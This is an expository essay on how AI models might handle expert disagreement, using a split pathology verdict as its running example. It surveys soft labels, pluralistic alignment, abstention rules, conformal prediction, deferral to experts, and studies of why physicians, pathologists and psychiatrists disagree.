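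Developers can also use the full spread of votes, known as soft labels, when they first train a model. If three people say a photograph shows a cat and two say a dog, the training target is 60% cat and 40% dog. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training on the majority label alone. It used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the model's probabilities were from the human votes. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% for ambiguous photographs, 16% for politeness ratings and 13% for pairs of sentences. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its own results average about 20%.) Accuracy hardly changed for photographs and politeness ratings, and it rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for pairs of sentences.

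Singh and colleagues conclude that when a case is truly ambiguous, the distribution of votes "is the ground truth". This is plausible for politeness, because whether a remark is rude may depend only on how people take it. It is much less plausible for the mole, because whether it would have spread didn't depend on what the pathologists thought. Soft labels can teach a model to predict pathologists' votes, but they can't correct an error that most pathologists share.

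### Votes as evidence

Another approach treats expert opinions as imperfect evidence about the right label. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) applied it to photographs of skin problems, which dermatologists had sorted into 419 conditions. Six dermatologists each listed the conditions they considered possible, usually ranking them. For one growth, five of the six listed melanoma, but only one put it alone in first place. Three put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or tied for first.

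The usual procedure combines such lists into one ranking and treats the top condition as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 distributions over conditions for each case, each reasonably consistent with the dermatologists' lists. They then checked how often the same condition came first. For this growth, hemangioma and melanoma could swap ranks. In at least a quarter of cases, the top condition was significantly uncertain. A model's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which distribution supplied the right answers, enough to change which of two similar models looks better.

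The method separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single vote count mixes. Suppose we start by assuming that every possible split of opinion on our mole is equally likely. After a vote of six to four, there is about a 73% chance that most pathologists in the wider profession would call it melanoma. After a vote of 60 to 40, the chance is about 98%. The larger panel makes us nearly sure of the majority view, but the profession still appears split about 60 to 40. Stutz and colleagues call uncertainty that more or better annotators can reduce "annotation uncertainty", and uncertainty that comes from limited information in the image "inherent uncertainty".

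Stutz and colleagues also informally discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and little of it to mistakes. But the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Someone using the method must decide how far to trust the annotators. Stutz and colleagues don't estimate this, but show results for a range of values. They assume that the annotators judge independently, so if all six dermatologists had learned the same mistaken rule, the calculation would not reveal it.

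### Keeping every view

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile argue in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that developers should stop removing disagreement from their data. They call this position perspectivism. In its weak form, developers collect many people's judgments but may then combine them into one label. In its strong form, they keep all the judgments when they train and test the model.

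One of their reasons is that a majority label can represent hardly anyone. In a study they describe, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of the 13 agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives a more extreme example from a data set of emotions in online comments. Five people labeled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and could each choose several emotions. The final data set kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the comment's only label was "approval", which three of the five had not picked.

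Strong perspectivism has another advantage if the records show who gave each verdict. If the same six pathologists say "melanoma" on slide after slide while the same four say "benign", the ten probably belong to two schools, and their votes carry much less information than ten independent ones. If the six are different people each time, shared training is a less likely explanation. Soft labels would be the same in both cases because they record only that the vote was six to four.

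Perspectivism is about data. What a language model should do with differing views when it answers a question is the subject of Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, who describe three forms of pluralism:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) The model would explain why some pathologists would call the mole melanoma and others benign.
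- Steerable pluralism means answering from a perspective that someone has chosen. A user could ask for the diagnosis that a pathologist who most fears missing a cancer would give.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. Asked about the mole many times, the model would say "melanoma" 60% of the time and "benign" 40% of the time.

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it would be a bad way to advise a patient. If pathologists are split six to four, a model that draws one of their verdicts at random has a 40% chance of answering "benign", and a patient who asks once has no way of knowing that another answer was possible. Telling the patient about the split would make the disagreement clear. Sorensen and colleagues say that the randomness of such draws is undesirable when a model's behavior needs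 tight control.

Overton pluralism avoids the lottery, and developers have begun to train for it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several defensible views, where an earlier system needed a set of specialized models and another to summarize their answers. Of the three forms, steerable pluralism is closest to a recommendation that depends on the user's values. But none of them requires a model to estimate how likely each answer is to be true, which is what the surgeon most needs to know.

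### Weak views, chosen experts and evasion

Showing a range of views can make a weak one look respectable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn range of reasonable answers may lead to false balance, as when a news program gives equal time to a scientist and a crank. They suggest that models could state how much support or certainty each answer has, but say current models struggle to do this. Reporting the share of experts who hold each view would keep a view held by 3% of them from looking like half of a debate. It would not help with the mole if the six pathologists who say melanoma rely on the same mistaken rule, because the weaker view would then have the larger share. The model also can't safely leave out small minorities. Cabitza and colleagues point out that some cases are so hard that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority.

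Opinion shares also depend on who counts as an expert. Suppose our ten pathologists are skin specialists. If 20 general pathologists then read the slide and five of them call it melanoma, the share falls from 60% to 11 out of 30, or 37%, and the majority is now for "benign", although the mole has not changed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state explicitly whose judgments they are using, such as those of a country or a subgroup. This discloses the choice but does not show that it was right. In principle, credence depends less on who counts as an expert. If the general pathologists do little better than chance on such slides, their votes should hardly change the probability of melanoma, however many of them there are.

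Reporting a distribution can also be a way to avoid judgment, as when a model has a view about the mole but says only that experts are divided. That criticism is less fair when the model gives its own probability, because it has then committed to something that can turn out to be wrong. If half of the moles it gave a 30% chance of being malignant prove malignant, its probabilities were too low. Where the disagreement is about values, a model can tell patients at what ratio surgery becomes worthwhile, which commits it on everything except the value judgment that is theirs to make.

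This defense works only if someone eventually learns the answers, and surgeons usually remove suspicious moles before anyone can see what they would have become. A developer can check a predicted opinion share at any time by asking more pathologists, but may never be able to check the probability the surgeon needs. So opinion shares will probably remain the easier target for training and testing, even for decisions that depend on something else.

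## The case for declining to answer

A probability, like a diagnosis, can influence a surgeon more than the evidence justifies. If a model gives the mole a 30% chance of being melanoma and nobody can check such estimates, the surgeon is relying on an untested number. A third view is that the model should give no verdict in such cases and pass the slide to a person. Researchers call declining to answer "abstention", or "deferral" when the case goes to a person.

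The main argument for declining is that people tend to follow a confident answer even when it is wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, cite a randomized trial in which physicians who saw mistaken suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy, although they had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it. When experts are split six to four, nobody has shown that a model's verdict deserves this much influence. A pathologist can also cut another slice or ask the patient whether the mole had been growing, which a model reading one slide can't do. The pathologist can also be held accountable if the diagnosis proves wrong.

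### Chow's rule

A model that declined every hard case would be of little use, so it needs a rule for when to abstain. C. K. Chow, who worked on character-recognition machines, published the standard rule in papers in 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for abstaining. The average penalty for answering is then the chance of being wrong, so the model should abstain when that chance is greater than c.

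If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a penalty of c = 0.3, a model that gives melanoma a 60% probability should abstain, because answering "melanoma" has an expected penalty of 0.4. For yes-or-no questions, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the model should abstain whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c, here between 30% and 70%. If c is above 0.5, the model should never abstain, because its more likely answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

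The rule uses the model's credence, not the share of experts holding each opinion. After the same six-to-four vote, the model should answer "melanoma" if its credence in melanoma is 84% and "benign" if that credence is 9%.

Following the rule takes less knowledge than reporting a good probability. If c is 0.2, the model should answer at either an 88% or a 96% chance of melanoma, so it doesn't need to distinguish the two. A developer only has to make sure the model's estimate falls on the correct side of two thresholds.

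*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for any loss function: abstain when the expected loss from answering reaches c. This matters for the mole because missing a melanoma is worse than operating needlessly. Suppose a missed melanoma has a loss of 5, a needless operation has a loss of 1, and abstaining still has a loss of 0.3. If p is the probability of melanoma, the expected loss is 5p for sending the patient home and 1 − p for operating. Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when p is between 6% and 70%. A model that gives the mole a 9% chance of being melanoma should now abstain, although "benign" is very probably right.

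### Answering only some cases

Because c is hard to quantify, developers usually choose a confidence threshold by trial. The model answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, which researchers call selective prediction. They judge the model by its accuracy at each level of coverage, the share of cases it answers. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a hate speech detector that could answer 88% of posts with 85% accuracy, 69% with 90% accuracy, or 48% with 95% accuracy.

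Better signals than plain confidence can improve this trade-off. In *DEGRE*, Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to predict when a group of medical imaging models would be wrong, using the group's confidence and its internal disagreement. Across twelve sets of scans, this cut the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 68% compared with a plain threshold. Some of the sets were tiny, however. The results for one set of head scans are consistent with a test of 30 images, in which the plain threshold declined five and got two of the other 25 wrong, while the new method declined two and got two of the other 28 wrong.

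In these studies, an answer is wrong if it differs from the reference label. Khurana and colleagues wanted their model to account for disagreement among the people who supply the labels. They trained small models to imitate 24 annotators, each of whom had labeled more than 2,000 posts, and combined these models' predictions to estimate how a crowd would judge a new post. The main model abstained when its probabilities were far from those predicted for the crowd. One post it abstained on called men trash. The model would otherwise have labeled the post harmless, but the reference label was hateful.

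Distance from the crowd is not enough by itself. If the model and the crowd both put a post at 60% hateful, the distance between them is zero and the model answers, even though people are split on the post. Khurana and colleagues therefore added a measure of the model's uncertainty to the score, and recommend always doing so.

The method did no better than a plain threshold on posts like those it was trained on. At 90% accuracy, it answered 69.8% of posts and the threshold answered 69.3%. At 95% accuracy, it answered 46.4% and the threshold 48.4%. The method did better than the threshold on three unfamiliar data sets. On one of them, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 73%, compared with 57% for the threshold. Khurana and colleagues chose whichever group of annotators worked best for each of these data sets, so the results there may somewhat overstate how well the method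 works.

The gain was larger when there were more votes to learn from. On sentence pairs each judged by 100 people, the method could answer 36% of pairs with 90% accuracy, compared with 8% for the threshold. However, the test had just 312 pairs, and hospitals rarely have 100 readings of one slide.

### When every answer agrees

Developers often ask a language model the same question several times and trust an answer that it repeats. Wang and colleagues studied when a system that works this way should abstain even though its answers agree. The system they studied asks one small language model the same multiple-choice medical question eight times. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

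On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round 59% of the time. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 29% of first rounds were unanimous, and 79% of those answers were wrong. The eight answers come from the same model, so they can all repeat a mistake it learned in training. When the system needed four rounds to agree on a MedQA question, it was wrong 58% of the time, compared with 13.4% when it agreed in the first round, perhaps partly because the model was instructed to aim for greater certainty in later rounds.

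To find the unanimous answers that were wrong, Wang and colleagues had the model write search queries that might support a different answer. The system retrieved the documents, and the model answered eight more times with those documents in view. On three sets of questions, the majority answer changed on 14.0% to 26.5% of the questions the model had first answered wrong, but on only 3.3% to 5.5% of those it had answered right. The content of the documents seems to have caused the changes. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

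Even so, about three quarters or more of the wrong answers survived the challenge. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, on the theory that real knowledge would produce the same reason each time. With both checks combined, a correct unanimous answer on MedQA scored higher than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

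They then used questions with known answers to set a threshold that should keep the error rate among answered questions below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. This is a modest gain, because answering all of them would have given an error rate of 13.4%, already under the limit. With more questions to set the threshold, the system could meet a stricter limit of 10%, but it then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions.

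The experiment used models with about eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and exam questions with an answer key. The same procedure could not set a threshold for moles like ours, because nobody could say which of the system's past answers were wrong. But the experiment still shows that a model's agreement with itself is a poor reason to answer.

### Sets of answers

A model can also partly abstain by ruling out some answers and leaving the rest open. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

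Suppose a hospital has 99 past slides with known diagnoses. For each slide, it records the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It takes the tenth lowest of these 99 numbers as a cutoff. On a new slide, the model lists every diagnosis whose probability is at or above the cutoff. If the new slide comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones, its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list omits it 10% of the time. The 10% rate holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

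If the cutoff is 0.25, a mole with a 60% chance of melanoma gets the set "melanoma or benign", which is the same as abstaining. A mole with an 85% chance gets "melanoma" alone. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, a doctor can still learn a lot from a set of four or five. But the guarantee is only an average over many cases, so the sets for difficult moles may miss the right answer much more than 10% of the time.

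The past slides need correct labels, which is a problem when experts disagree. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) point out that if the labels come from majority votes, the guarantee covers only the majority's answer. They tested this on 1,949 cases, using the same 419 skin conditions as their study of uncertain labels. They wanted the sets to contain the right answer 73% of the time, to match their model's accuracy. When they set the cutoff with majority labels, the sets contained the top-voted condition about as often as intended, but captured only 62% of the total weight that the dermatologists' opinions spread across conditions. Some sets left out melanoma even though dermatologists had listed it.

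To fix this, they draw several labels for each past case in proportion to expert opinion. If experts split six to four between melanoma and benign on a mole, ten draws would give about six "melanoma" labels and four "benign". They then set the cutoff using all the drawn labels. This raised the coverage of expert opinion to the intended 73%, but increased the average set from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

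Drawing several labels per case also weakens the mathematical guarantee. If the user accepts a miss rate of 27%, the proof only rules out a miss rate above 54%. In experiments, though, the sets did about as well as intended. Stutz and colleagues show how to get close to the original guarantee by setting aside some past cases for a further correction. They also acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage of the true condition when nobody observes it.

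Sets of this kind can help people decide. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Cresswell and colleagues in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. This may be because people can tell from a larger set that the case is hard.

### The cost of asking a person

So far c has been a fixed number, but when a model abstains, someone else has to answer and may also be wrong. The penalty for deferring is the expert's chance of error plus a penalty for using the expert's time. Suppose the model would be wrong 40% of the time on moles like this one, and the penalty for a pathologist's time is 0.02. A pathologist who errs 35% of the time is worth consulting, because the total penalty is 0.37, but at a 45% error rate the total rises to 0.47 and the model should not defer. The time penalty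 also grows when other patients are waiting, a problem that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies. If a backlog raises it to 0.06, even the better pathologist is no longer worth consulting, because the total is 0.41.

Selective prediction omits this calculation and, as Khurana and colleagues note, assumes that whoever takes over will do well enough. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, drops that assumption. Developers train the system on past cases and the experts' answers to them, so that it learns where both the experts and the model err. It then hands over a case only when the expert is likely to do better. On slides where pathologists do hardly better than chance, deferring would gain little, so such a system may answer many of the cases on which experts are most divided.

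An expert's error rate may also change when a model chooses which cases the expert sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays. The rarer of two classes made up only about 3% of the images. When the methods deferred a tenth of all images, that tenth included 38% to 48% of the rarer class. A doctor reviewing the deferred cases would see a much higher share of the rarer class than usual.

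To see how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The volunteers correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. They were not experts and nobody had told them what mix to expect, so doctors who know how the model selects cases may do better.

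Clinicians may also treat a withheld prediction as information. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of a model's predictions undid part of the harm from inaccurate ones, but that clinicians then missed more conditions and treated patients less often than they did without AI. Perhaps they assumed that no prediction meant nothing was wrong. The harm appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI before, which suggests that training might prevent it.

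### Sending the case back to the experts

The main objection to abstention is that it returns the case to the experts who disagree. If the model declines to judge our mole and one of the ten pathologists decides instead, the patient has a 60% chance of hearing "melanoma" and a 40% chance of hearing "benign", so the treatment depends on who is on duty.

Asking more pathologists helps less than one might expect. Suppose the hospital gets a second opinion on the mole, and a third if the first two disagree. Of the 120 possible groups of three from the panel of ten, 80 have a majority for melanoma, so the patient would still hear "benign" a third of the time.

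Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, tested this arrangement using readings from the 187 pathologists in the American skin study. They formed every possible group of three pathologists who had read the same slide, about 11.6 million combinations, and took the majority verdict, or the middle one if all three differed. A single reading disagreed with the specialists' consensus 47.9% of the time. Second opinions on every case reduced this only to 44.8%. Those second opinions halved the share of readings that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but left the share that were too mild at about 42%.

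Like the study's other figures, these rates are higher than those in ordinary practice. The pathologists also read the cases separately, and might have learned something from discussing them. But the small improvement suggests that pathologists often err in the same direction.

The choice of expert mattered more than the number of opinions. For thin invasive melanomas, general pathologists disagreed with the consensus in 66% of readings, compared with 44% for pathologists with special training in skin disease. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* found that second opinions at a regional melanoma unit significantly improved patients' treatment. Deferring to a specialist may therefore improve a model's answers considerably, but if our ten pathologists are already the best available, there is no better group to defer to.

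The pathologists were also quite good at choosing when to ask for help. They wanted a second opinion in 43% of readings. Getting one only in those cases reduced disagreement with the consensus to 45.5%, which was most of the benefit of getting one for every slide. This is some support for selective deferral, though the total benefit was small.

Deferral is more useful when the person who takes over can find out something new. Suppose the chance of melanoma is 60%, and an extra stain would correctly identify 90% of melanomas and 90% of benign moles. A positive result would raise the probability of melanoma to 93%, and a negative one would lower it to 14%. Acting on the stain would reduce the chance of error from 40% to 10%, so it is worth ordering if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.3 times the harm of a wrong diagnosis. The model could request the stain itself, and Wang and colleagues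 mention a system called MediQ that asks follow-up questions when information is missing. Seeking more information helps only when it can reduce the split among experts.

Abstention also makes sense when the choice belongs to the person affected. If the pathologists agree that the mole has a 15% chance of spreading and differ only over which mistake is worse, the patient has a better claim than the pathologists or the model to decide which risk to take. The model should withhold a verdict but still report the 15% figure, because the patient needs it to decide.

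If no further test would help and the patient has no strong preference, deferral may only replace the model's errors with a pathologist's. It does at least give the decision to a person who can be held accountable for it. But this benefit is uncertain, because *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks of systems in which a model and a person share a decision. If the pathologist on duty calls the mole benign and it spreads, the pathologist can reply that four of ten experts would have made the same diagnosis, and that the model had referred the slide.

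## What the split is made of

Supporters of the three views give different advice partly because they have different kinds of disagreement in mind. Someone who wants a single answer may be thinking of tired or hurried experts who make mistakes a steady model would avoid. Someone who prefers a distribution may be thinking of experts who have all the facts and weigh them differently. Abstention makes most sense when the slide lacks information that a person could find out. Each view could be right for the kind of split its supporters have in mind, so we need to know why the ten pathologists split six to four before choosing one.

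Counting votes doesn't show what the split is made of, so researchers have to change one condition of the experts' judgment at a time and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

### Finding the cause

Some disagreements are only apparent. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes how an adjudicator sorted two annotators' conflicting answers about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Some pairs of answers meant the same thing in different words, and in others both were correct but one gave more detail. Other conflicts came from slips that would not change any clinical decision, or from an ambiguous question or record. Only one category consisted of serious clinical disagreements, in which the annotators reached different conclusions that called for different management.

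If the experts really do disagree, four tests can help to find out why.

| What researchers do | What it means if disagreement shrinks | What a model could do about such a split |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each expert several times and use their most common verdict | The experts were inconsistent | Give the answer the experts usually reach |
| Supply missing facts | The experts were guessing, and guessed differently | Ask for the facts, or defer to someone who can get them |
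| Sharpen the categories | The experts used the same word in different ways | Describe the case in terms that don't depend on the word |
| Let the experts discuss the case | Some experts had overlooked evidence or an argument | Give the answer along with whatever changed their minds |

The disagreement that remains after all four tests is irreducible, and it is usually about theory, such as how a certain kind of tumor develops, or about values, such as which mistake is worse. A later discovery may settle a dispute over theory, but it can't settle one over values.

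The first test matters even to researchers interested only in the other three. Suppose a laboratory adds a stain to the slide of the mole and three of the ten pathologists change their verdicts. If three would have done so anyway on rereading the old slide, the stain made no difference. A fair experiment therefore needs a second group that rereads the slide without the stain. Such inconsistency can be large. In the American skin study, pathologists who reread a slide changed its class about three quarters as often as two different pathologists disagreed about it.

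Discussion can also mislead, because people may give in to the most senior or stubborn person in the room. A private vote afterward is better evidence of agreement than a show of hands. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which matches remedies to causes of disagreement, treats discussion as a way to focus arguments on the exact points in dispute. A common remedy for unclear tasks is a rubric, a written guide to how to judge. But groups of experts may also disagree about what the criteria should be, which clearer wording can't fix.

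The best available evidence on these causes comes from separate studies that each look at one or two of them.

### Missing facts

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer medical questions. The physicians graded AI replies rather than diagnosing patients. Each read a conversation, the AI's reply and one criterion for a good reply, then marked whether the reply met it. In total, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

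The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on neither and includes real differences between good and bad answers. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance due to disagreement is half the chance that two graders of the same case differ, which comes to about 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement made up roughly 60% of it. Almost all of that 60% is a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise. Somewhat more than 20% of the total reflects the quality of the answers.

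Nobody can separate the two kinds of noise here, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the large remainder. They base this on a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who had diagnosed atypia repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time. The estimate is a guess from a very different task, and only having physicians grade the same cases again could confirm it.

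The researchers found no small group of people or questions that accounted for the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases were disputed. The criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably not help much.

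Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share disputed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

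When context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 28% of cases were disputed, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. The odds of a dispute were therefore 0.39 and 0.15, a ratio of about 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, although the interval for its odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.25, does not rule out a small one.

Two physicians who would treat a patient differently may still agree that a good reply should say the evidence is mixed. If so, both will mark the criterion as met. This could explain why, contrary to what one would expect, physicians don't disagree most when medicine has no clear answer. The result suggests that physicians can agree on whether a model has handled an open question well, which is mildly encouraging for models that report uncertainty. It doesn't show that genuine uncertainty has no effect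 on diagnosis.

The finding about missing context is also tentative, because nobody supplied the missing facts to see whether the physicians then agreed, and questions that lack context may differ from the others in other ways. The categories in the table explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has some other cause. Still, when a user has left out something important, asking for it takes little effort, and a model should probably do that before it answers, reports a split or gives up.

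### Where one category ends and the next begins

Prostate cancer experts often disagree about labels even when they see much the same thing. Pathologists describe the tumor's glands by pattern, which in these cancers ranges from 3, with fairly well-formed glands, to 5, with hardly any. The Gleason score usually combines two patterns and puts the more extensive one first, so 3 + 4 means mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4, and 4 + 3 means the reverse.

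Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, studied 87 biopsies that 23 leading specialists had graded independently from photographs. In 36 of them (41.4%), no grade won the votes of two thirds of the panel. The researchers had deliberately included hard cases, so this rate would be lower in ordinary practice. They then reviewed the 36 biopsies and found four main causes of disagreement:

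- In 13 biopsies, some glands looked poorly formed, which would make the score 3 + 4. But the laboratory might simply have cut normal-looking pattern 3 glands at an angle, in which case the score should be 3 + 3.
- In 8, the specialists disagreed about whether a small area of pattern 3 was large enough to count.
- In 7, they disagreed about whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 covered more of the tumor.
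- In 6, they disagreed about whether the tumor contained a small area of pattern 5.

The other two involved unusual features. In the 15 biopsies where the dispute was about the amount of pattern 3, the specialists were dividing a continuous range into grades, and a tumor near a dividing line could fall on either side. The 13 biopsies with doubtful glands pose a similar problem, because grading rules from 2014 require more than occasional poorly formed glands for pattern 4, and specialists can interpret "occasional" differently. Egevad and colleagues describe cancer grading as partly "an arbitrary segmentation of a continuous scale".

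Sharper definitions would help with only some of these cases. The line between 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 is already exact, because it depends on which pattern covers more of the tumor. Experts still disagree because they estimate the areas by eye, so better measurement would help more than a better definition. For the 13 biopsies with doubtful glands, another slice might show whether the glands were really malformed, so the disagreement may come from missing information as well as a vague category.

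Some distinctions between scores may not be worth arguing about. Egevad and colleagues note that in recent research, patients with scores of 4 + 3 and 4 + 4 did not have very different outcomes, and they suggest that the distinction may be unnecessary. For a tumor near the border between the two, a model could report that about 95% of it is pattern 4 without choosing a score. Experts who disagreed about the score might well accept that description, and a doctor would lose little by not having a single grade.

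### Psychiatrists with different standards

Clear instructions and some discussion do not always lead experts to agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

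Their ratings still showed little agreement. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities. Under the guidelines the researchers used, anything below 0.40 is poor. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was −0.203 for that quality, below the 0 expected by chance.

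The negative figure mostly reflects a large, consistent difference in strictness. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. Expert A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

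Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes could be most dangerous. Their ratings deviated from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

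Developers commonly settle such disputes by adjudication, in which a senior expert or further discussion decides each case. Jafari and colleagues argue that this would produce a false consensus. The psychiatrists had already discussed the scales, and pressing them further might only measure their willingness to conform. One of them would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct rating. B doubted this, saying, "There's no blood test for a good response."

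This is a good argument where the psychiatrists want different things, but the study can't show how much of their disagreement comes from that. They held their discussion before the ratings and never met afterward to go over the replies they disagreed about. They also rated each reply only once, so some of the differences may be occasion noise. Another cause, which B mentioned, is that each rater had to imagine who would receive the reply and might imagine a different person. The raters lacked information about the user, and a few details might have removed some of the disagreement.

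Even the dispute over boundaries is partly about definitions. The scale covered both whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it should. A and C would presumably agree on the first if asked directly. Separate scales would reduce the disagreement to what an AI owes its users, and more training in how to use the scale probably would not remove that.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that tries to separate ambiguity in a standard from deep disagreement among reasonable experts, which the team calls "reasonable pluralism". Several team members work at Forum AI, a company that uses expert judgment to evaluate AI models. When experts keep disagreeing about how to apply a standard, the team first suspects that the standard is ambiguous and rewrites it. If the disagreement is instead a case of reasonable pluralism, the team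 passes the case to a larger group of experts, and if they can't agree either, the majority decides.

Rewriting standards seems to work quite well. Two experts given the team's final rules judged whether about 160 AI answers on political topics were neutral, and their alpha was 0.72. The psychiatrists' highest alpha on any quality was 0.21. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, partly because a yes-or-no judgment is simpler than a five-point scale. But neutrality sounds at least as contested as boundaries, so the result suggests that careful rules can remove much disagreement.

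However, experts could agree on how to apply a rule, such as a definition of neutrality, while all thinking it a bad one. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people may draw the lines elsewhere. Their method therefore moves part of the dispute to the people who write the standards, where a user who sees only the final score is less likely to notice it.

The final majority vote hides the minority's view. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that single labels can erase meaningful ambiguity, and plan to mark contested cases. Jafari and colleagues would go further and ask experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so that developers can keep each approach's ratings separate. For a dispute over values, this seems better than a vote because developers would at least have to choose an approach openly.

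### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave 22 people eight weeks to discuss whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse of civilization that lasts at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024.

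The project was an adversarial collaboration, a method Daniel Kahneman pioneered out of frustration with scholars who talked past one another. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* explains, opponents first identify exactly where they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter, then gather that evidence and publish it together. Most of the evidence for this project did not exist yet, so the participants looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

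Half of the participants were skeptics, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The other half were AI safety researchers and other specialists who were concerned about the risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated online and met opponents one-on-one in video calls.

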